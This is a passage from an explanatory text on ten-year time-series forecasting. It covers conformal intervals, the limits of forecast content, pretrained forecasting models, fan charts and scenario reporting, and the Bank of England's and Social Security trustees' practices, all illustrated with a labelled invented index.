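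Wang and Hyndman's *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) also uses the correlation between errors of overlapping forecasts. Successive $h$-step errors share innovations, so they behave approximately like a moving-average process of order $h-1$, and recent errors help predict the next one. The method averages that prediction with a second one, based on the errors at shorter horizons from the same starting date, and uses the average to shift the interval.

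For a ten-year forecast from annual data, this would mean fitting nine moving-average terms to 11 errors. Reaching the long-run guarantee also takes a long time, because the outcome of a forecast made in 2026 is known only in 2036. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes an R package for these methods, notes that longer horizons need more history and involve a longer delay.

Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, observe that existing methods either treat horizons separately, ignoring the links between them, or produce intervals that are too wide because they require coverage at all horizons together. Their method adjusts the horizons jointly and produced narrower intervals on driving, climate and public-health data. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) instead compresses the errors of a whole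 future path into one number, but warns that a plain sum of squared errors can give too much weight to later horizons, where errors are usually larger. With either method, a 40-year history still contains only four separate decades.

### When a forecast adds nothing to the historical mean

At some horizon, a model's forecast of a stationary series stops being better than the series' historical mean. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast*, measure this with the forecast content,

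$$C(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model at horizon } h}{\text{mean squared error of the historical mean}}.$$

Forecast content is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than predicting the mean. For a first-order autoregression with a known coefficient $\phi$, content $h$ years ahead equals $\phi^{2h}$. With a coefficient of 0.5, content falls below 5 percent in year 3. With 0.9, it is still 12 percent at ten years and falls below 5 percent only in year 15. Errors in the estimated coefficients lower these figures and can make content negative.

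Galbraith and Tkacz estimated forecast content for US and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, using autoregressions and models that combine up to 229 other series. Growth in GDP and industrial production was hard to forecast beyond the shortest horizons. Inflation forecasts still had content at 36 months, the longest horizon they tried for monthly data, though a shift in average inflation during the period may have exaggerated this. Forecasts in about 80 published studies often extended well beyond the estimated limit. Central Banking's *Bundesbank paper asks ‘how far can we forecast?’* reports a similar result from Bundesbank research by Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel, whose tests typically found forecasts uninformative after a few quarters.

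These limits apply to growth, not to the level. Knowing that the invented index stands at 100 today still improves a forecast of its level, since its historical average is about 55. But the random walk forecasts growth at the historical average of 3 percent from the first year onwards, so its growth forecast has zero content at every horizon.

A model can improve the prediction interval without improving the point forecast. In Lunsford and West's test, the AR(1)'s point forecasts for stationary series were about as accurate as the historical mean at every horizon. But its ten-year intervals covered 70 percent of outcomes, compared with 50 percent for intervals that assumed independent draws, because the AR(1) accounted for good years tending to follow good years.

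### Pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2023, researchers have built large neural networks that train on many series from different fields and then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this helps conformal methods, because all the data that would have gone into fitting can go into calibration. The gain would be modest for the invented index, since even a model that needed only one past observation would give 31 ten-year errors, from four separate decades.

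In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five pretrained models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, an earlier kind of neural network, on six datasets. For each forecast percentile, they measured the gap between the stated probability that an outcome would fall below it and the share of outcomes that did, then averaged the gaps. The pretrained models' average gaps were generally about 5 percentage points or less, and smaller than ARIMA's. The gaps grew with the horizon for all models, but on several datasets the pretrained models' gaps were still near 5 points at 64 steps ahead. Those datasets were hourly or daily, so 64 steps is about two months at most. On monthly patent data, every model was poorly calibrated.

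Some of these models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, they add their median forecast to the data as if it were an observation and forecast again. Adler and colleagues explain that this resets the uncertainty each time, which harms the forecast distribution. Feeding back random draws instead, along many simulated paths, carries the uncertainty forward, as simulating an ARIMA model does.

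*Foundation or Formula* (2026) tested Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 on simulated series from nine kinds of process. Over the first 12 steps, its 80% intervals contained 78.8% of outcomes, compared with 76.0% for R's automatic ARIMA search. Over steps 25 to 48, coverage fell to 76.0% and 72.0% respectively.

One of the processes grew and then levelled off at about 200. For series that had already flattened when the forecast started, TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 by step 48, and two other pretrained models also predicted declines. The automatic ARIMA forecasts had less than a third of TimesFM-3's error, and repeating the last season had an even smaller error. Over a decade, a mistake like this would matter far more than a few percentage points of interval coverage.

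Average coverage can hide errors at particular horizons. An 80 percent interval that covers 90 percent of outcomes in the first five years and 70 percent in the last five has 80 percent coverage overall. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that the error measured on pooled horizons is never larger than the average of the errors measured at each horizon. The paper also corrects the foundation models' probabilities using the earliest 20 percent of the forecasts and tests the corrected probabilities on the rest. The correction reduced the horizon-by-horizon error in 62 percent of model-dataset combinations.

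Unlike an ARIMA backtest, a ten-year backtest of these models may be distorted by data from after the forecast date. If the training data included US output up to 2024, a "forecast" made from 1990 data may draw on what happened afterwards. Adler and colleagues chose datasets that, as far as they knew, were mostly absent from the models' training data, but that is much harder for well-known economic series. For a model trained on data up to 2025, the first ten-year forecasts free of this problem can't be checked until 2035.

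## Reporting a ten-year forecast that rests on the model's assumptions

A 40-year series contains too few separate decades for a backtest to show whether a ten-year interval has the right width, so readers have to judge the forecast largely by its assumptions. They can do that only if the forecaster writes the assumptions down, as Chatfield recommends.

### What the report should contain

A report of a ten-year ARIMA forecast needs six things, in this order:

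1. The point forecast in words. For a random walk with drift, it is the last value plus ten times the average past change (in logarithms, if the forecaster took them). Chatfield warns that too many digits imply an accuracy the forecast does not have, so 135 is better than 134.99.
2. The interval, always with its probability.
3. The assumptions that set the interval's width. The order of differencing comes first because it usually matters most, followed by the years of data behind the drift and the standard deviation.
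4. The same forecast under at least one rival model that the data cannot rule out.
5. The backtest record, including how many separate decades it covers.
6. The events that would void the forecast.

An event voids the forecast if it breaks one of the model's assumptions. For a price index, this could be a change in how the publisher calculates it or a new law that caps prices. The forecaster can also add a numerical check. If the random walk with drift is right, the invented index has a 95% chance of being between about 92 and 130 in three years, so a value outside that range is a good reason to refit the model. But the check detects only large changes. If the drift fell from 0.03 to 0.01 today, the index would be outside the range in three years only about 9% of the time. The forecaster therefore has to identify most of the events that would void the forecast from knowledge of the subject.

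### The invented index reported two ways

The shortest report is a chart with a line that climbs from 100 to 135, captioned "The index will reach 135 in ten years." The arithmetic is correct, but readers cannot tell that the model is also consistent with 95 or 190. The line rises every year, although the model implies a 28 percent chance that the index will fall next year.

The longer report takes a paragraph:

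> If the index keeps growing at its average rate for the past 40 years, about 3% a year, it will stand at about 135 in ten years. It is as likely to end above that figure as below it. There is a 95% chance that it will end between about 95 and 191 if average growth stays the same and yearly growth varies as much as it has so far. Future shocks account for about 80% of the forecast variance, and the error in estimating average growth from 40 years of data accounts for the rest. The range assumes that every shock shifts the index permanently. If the index instead returns slowly to a fixed trend line, the forecast is still about 135, but the range narrows to between 110 and 166. Forty years of data are not enough to tell which is right. In a test on earlier data, the 95% range contained the outcome in 10 of 11 cases, but those cases cover only two separate decades. A change in how the publisher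 calculates the index would make the forecast invalid.

(The backtest result is invented, like the index.)

The narrower range comes from the trend line with persistent deviations. A trend line with independent deviations would be a poor comparison, because 40 observations are probably enough to rule it out.

Removing the 20 percent of the variance due to the drift would make the range only about 11 percent narrower, because the width is proportional to the square root of the variance. The variance shares add up to 100 percent only within the chosen model. They leave out the chance that the model is wrong, so the rival model's range needs to be in the same paragraph.

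### Choosing the interval and the quantity

The table gives the invented index's year-ten range at four probabilities, including the uncertainty in the drift.

| Probability | Range in year ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 120 to 152 |
| 80% | 108 to 169 |
| 90% | 101 to 181 |
| 95% | 95 to 191 |

The 80% range is a good headline figure because, as in the earlier example of a changing drift, it depends less on rare events. The 95% range should appear beside it for readers who would be hurt by an extreme outcome. For the invented index, the 95% range includes a fall over the decade, but the 90% range does not. A 50% range is useful as the dark centre of a chart, but readers who see it alone can easily mistake it for the limits of what could happen.

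The reported quantity should match the decision. Someone who will sell an asset linked to the index in year ten needs the year-ten level. An investor comparing the index with a fixed interest rate needs average growth, but a report that gives average growth should also give the level, because the same forecast looks more precise as a growth rate.

A firm whose yearly income is proportional to the index needs a forecast of the index's average level over the decade. For the invented index, the median forecast of that average, taken as the geometric mean of the ten yearly levels, is about 118, with a 95% interval of 96 to 146. The top of this interval is about 1.5 times the bottom, compared with twice the bottom for year ten, because the early years are easier to forecast. A firm that used the year-ten interval to plan its total income would overstate its growth and its risk.

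### Fan charts, sample paths and scenarios

A fan chart shows the forecast as a line or dark band, with lighter bands around it for wider ranges with higher probability. It shows how uncertainty grows with the horizon, but each year's range applies only to that year, so the chart does not show how a single future might move from year to year.

Sample paths, which are simulated futures drawn as separate lines, show readers that the index may fall for several years and still end above 135. But the apparent spread depends on the number of lines. In year ten, the distance between the highest and lowest of five paths averages about 60 percent of the 95% interval's width in logarithms. With 100 paths, it averages nearly 130 percent. Readers who take the outermost lines as limits will therefore infer different limits from charts with different numbers of paths. Drawing a few paths over a fan chart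 avoids this because the bands show the probabilities.

Scenarios are possible futures with a stated cause, such as a war that raises energy prices. They suit risks that past data barely cover, but they usually come without probabilities. The newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* argues that a single forecast with a fan is the wrong format when the economy's structure may be changing. It proposes several scenarios, each with its own narrative and uncertainty bands, along with signposts that would indicate which one is unfolding. The two drifts considered earlier for the invented index, 0.03 and the slower 0.01 of the last ten years, could each be a scenario with its own range.

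### How people read these displays

In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested six displays of an inflation forecast on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. The displays were a point forecast alone, a fan chart, a single range, a box-and-whisker plot, a speedometer and a dot plot, in which each dot was one forecaster's prediction. The researchers simulated five inflation histories and paired them with displays at random to avoid favoring any display with an easier history. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

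About 80 percent of the public and more than 95 percent of the experts identified the most likely value, whichever display they saw. Their judgments of uncertainty did depend on the display. A point forecast alone contains no information about uncertainty, so the correct answer was "can't tell". Half of the public answered correctly, and the other half thought the forecast showed little uncertainty. Experts made this mistake much less often.

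Many people also read the dot plot as showing low uncertainty, although it showed only how much nine forecasters disagreed. Plotting the ten-year point forecasts of several rival models could cause the same confusion. The random walk with drift and the trend line both forecast 135 for the invented index, so a reader might take two identical dots as a sign of certainty.

Participants rated how easy each display was to understand on a scale from 1 to 7.

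| Display | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Fan chart | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Speedometer | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The fan chart ranked second to the point forecast in both groups, and most people who saw it thought it showed moderate uncertainty. McMahon and colleagues judged it the best display of both the expected value and the uncertainty. Their charts covered only three periods ahead and did not include sample paths or scenarios, so the results are indirect evidence about a ten-year fan whose upper limit is twice its lower limit.

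### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out the range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore the forecast. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (2021), by Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen, gives some support to this fear. In their laboratory experiments, participants made larger forecast errors when shown projections with a distribution than when shown point projections. They were also less sure of their own forecasts and found the central bank's projections less credible.

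Rholes later worked with McMahon, Naylor and Peter Rickards on an experiment that also examined what happens after a forecast is wrong. They asked 1,600 people in the UK for their inflation expectations at four stages. Participants saw a central bank's point forecast or fan chart, then an outcome that missed the forecast by a random amount, then an updated forecast in the same format.

At first, the point forecast kept expectations slightly closer to the central bank's view, in line with the earlier result. After a miss, expectations moved away sharply, especially when the miss was large and took inflation further from its target, but they moved much less among people who had seen a fan chart. A revised forecast brought expectations only part of the way back. The public underestimated how uncertain inflation was, and a fan chart made their estimates more realistic, particularly when it covered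 90 percent of outcomes rather than 70 percent.

Both studies find the initial drawback, and the later one also finds a benefit that appears only after a miss. A ten-year forecast is certain to miss at times, and readers can compare the line with the data every year. If the invented index stands at 97 next year, readers who saw only the line will think the forecast has failed, but those who saw next year's range of 93 to 114 will have no reason to think so.

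Central banks also differ from most forecasters, which limits what these experiments can show. People's inflation expectations can affect inflation, so a central bank has a reason to want everyone to expect the same number. Rholes and Petersen found that projections were much less credible when participants had no need to coordinate with others. Most ten-year forecasts do not affect the outcome, so a forecaster gains little by getting readers to agree on 135.

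In a large online experiment, McMahon and Rholes, in *Building central bank credibility*, found that recent performance strongly affected a forecast's perceived credibility, especially when that performance had been poor. People gave too little credit for a long history of accurate forecasts, but explaining the context of past errors raised credibility considerably. This is a reason to print the whole backtest record with a sentence explaining each large miss, since readers will otherwise judge the forecast by the latest miss.

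### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England's fan charts show its forecasts for inflation and growth about three years ahead. In July 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended publishing alternative scenarios and putting less emphasis on the central forecast. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, he also said that the fan charts had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and "should be eliminated".

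The Bank of England (2024) welcomed all 12 recommendations of the Bernanke Review and committed to acting on them. Economists who follow the Bank had mixed feelings about losing the fan chart and supported scenarios only with reservations, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November still has fan charts for inflation, growth and unemployment around a central projection, along with two scenarios. One assumes higher energy prices that feed through strongly to wages and other prices, and the other assumes weaker demand. For the end of 2027, inflation is 4.0 percent in the central projection, 5.5 percent in the energy scenario and 3.6 percent in the weak-demand scenario.

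The Bank now sets the width of its fans from its own forecast errors since 2004. The darkest band should contain 30 percent of outcomes and the whole fan 90 percent. The Bank no longer skews the fans to reflect the committee's view of whether the risks lie above or below the projection, and uses scenarios to present those risks instead. This answers part of the criticism, because readers can tell which part of the display comes from past errors and which from judgement.

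The Bank leaves its pandemic errors out of the calculation because it considers that period exceptional. The 90 percent therefore applies to a future without a similar shock, and any forecaster who drops a crisis year should state that condition next to the chart. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the growth fans less so. A forecaster with 40 annual observations has too few ten-year errors to copy the Bank's method, so the fan has to come from the model's formula, and the caption should state this.

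### When to leave out the point forecast

In April 2026, a few months before that report, the Bank published three scenarios for the effects of the conflict in the Middle East, without a central forecast. Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, says in the speech *Central reservations* that the only similar case in recent memory was May 2020, when the Bank replaced its forecast with a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

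Taylor argues that a central forecast is necessary even if the Bank does not publish it, because nobody can build a scenario without knowing what it departs from. He defends the fan on similar grounds: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." If the Bank gives no central view, markets and commentators will supply their own. He also repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people shown three scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the most likely.

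From A to C, the three April scenarios combined increasingly severe energy prices with stronger effects on wages and other prices. In Taylor's reconstruction of the missing forecast, the path built on the Bank's usual assumptions lay between A and B, so a reader who treated B as the central forecast would have expected too much inflation. Bank staff put the energy prices in C at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. With that figure beside the chart, readers would have been less likely to treat the three scenarios as equally probable.

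One good reason to leave the point forecast out of a ten-year ARIMA forecast is that the possible outcomes may fall into two groups. Chatfield notes that the distribution of a future value can have two peaks, and that a sensible prediction region may then consist of two separate intervals. Suppose a court will decide next year whether a regulator may freeze the invented index at about 100. The index will then end near 100 or around 135, and a forecast of 117 would describe neither outcome well. The forecaster should report both outcomes, with the probability of each ruling if there is any basis for estimating it.

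The other reason to omit a central forecast is that several models fit the data about equally well but give point forecasts so far apart that their average would mislead, as with METR's estimates of how fast AI task lengths double. The forecaster should then name each model and report its forecast. A wide interval alone is not a good enough reason, since readers will make up their own central figure if the report does not give one.

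### Social Security's high-cost and low-cost scenarios

Scenarios published without probabilities can also differ greatly in likelihood without readers knowing it. The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, publish middle, low-cost and high-cost projections for each economic variable. In the 2021 version of their study, Lunsford and West compared the 2021 projections with statistical forecasts of the average for 2021–2045, fitted to 48 years of data.

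The table gives annual percentages. The simple model is a first-order autoregression for the first three rows and a random walk for interest rates. MWd is Müller and Watson's model for series of unknown persistence. The last column is a rough calculation of how often the trustees' range would contain the outcome if the simple model's errors were normal.

| Variable | Trustees' middle projection | Trustees' range | Simple model, 68% | MWd, 68% | Chance of landing in trustees' range |
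|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per head | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 0.7 to 2.3 | About 55% |
| Productivity growth | 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.0 | About 80% |
| Inflation | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | −0.4 to 5.1 | About 25% |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1 | 3.3 to 5.1 | −1.7 to 3.7 | 0.0 to 5.8 | About 15% |

By this calculation, the trustees' range for productivity is about five times as likely to contain the outcome as their range for interest rates, though the ranges look similar in kind. A reader who plans around all four ranges as equally reliable will be much too confident about inflation and interest rates.

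The trustees do not claim any probability for their ranges, and an economist at Social Security told Lunsford and West that nobody should judge the ranges by a model's confidence intervals. Lunsford and West replied that they were only comparing the two, and that scenarios can serve the trustees' purposes even if some are more likely to fail than others. The economist also said the trustees think the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s is unlikely to return. That may be right, and it would justify a narrower range than the models give. But this judgement about the future accounts for much of the gap, so it should be stated with the range.

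The statistical intervals have problems too. Lunsford and West doubt that long-term interest rates could average −1.7 percent for 25 years, since nominal rates have a practical floor. But in their tests on past data, the intervals for interest rates were usually too narrow.

### Whether a wide range helps a planner

A planner who is given a single figure instead of a range of 95 to 191 still has to choose a plan, but the single figure hides that choice. Planners may find the range unhelpful because it seems compatible with almost any plan, and Chatfield describes a sales manager who asks for a single target figure for the same reason. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make, and making too much or too little will cost money.

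A planner who knows what each error costs can use the range to choose a plan. Suppose a fund must decide now how much to set aside for a payment proportional to the index in year ten, and each point of shortfall costs four times as much as each point of surplus. The cheapest plan on average is to provide for the level that the index has an 80 percent chance of being below in year ten. That level is 157 under the random walk with drift and 147 under the trend line with persistent deviations. A fund that used only the forecast line, which reaches 135, would set aside too little in either case. If shortfall and surplus cost the same, 135 is the best plan under both models, and the width of the range affects only how large a loss the fund should be ready to bear.

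The interval's width also helps in deciding when to commit. In five years the forecaster will know half of the shocks, and the 95% interval for year ten will be about a third narrower in logarithms. A fund that can postpone part of its decision until then benefits from waiting, which a single-line forecast would not show. The objection to wide intervals is right when no available plan could cope with both ends of the range and no part of the decision can wait. Even then, the interval shows that the commitment is risky, which a narrower but unjustified range would have hidden.

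### Whether long projections express their authors' views

In *The Future Has No Data*, Gilman (2026) argues that population projections reaching more than a generation ahead are "ideological" documents. A projection for 2100 depends on how many children women will have in the 2060s, 2070s and 2080s. Most of those women have not been born, so demographers cannot survey or observe them and must rely on a belief about how societies develop. Gilman thinks better methods cannot remove this problem.

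He supports this with the history of the field. French elites in the nineteenth century feared that low birth rates were weakening France against Germany, and that fear helped create demography as a discipline. Jacques Bertillon, the leading French demographer around 1900, founded a lobby group for higher birth rates and wanted bans on contraception and abortion. The theories of the time also could not explain why fertility stayed below replacement level in peacetime, as it did between the world wars.

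Gilman exempts projections for five, ten or perhaps twenty years, which he says can credibly extrapolate from current trends. This is reasonable for ten years because nearly every woman who will have a child in that time is already at least five years old, so forecasters have to guess only at these women's choices and not at their numbers. Lunsford and West's later tests on past data also support the exemption. An autoregression for population growth, which contains no theory of why people have children, had about the right ten-year coverage.

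A weaker form of his argument still applies at ten years. The 41 observations cannot settle the choice between a random walk and a trend line, so the forecaster has to choose on some other basis, perhaps a theory of what moves the index, a habit of the field, or a program's default setting. Readers cannot see this view in the numbers, although it is not ideology in Gilman's sense. It is easy to replace, unlike a belief about the choices of people not yet born. Anyone who disagrees with the order of differencing can fit the other model to the same data and see how far the range moves, if the report says which model the forecaster used.
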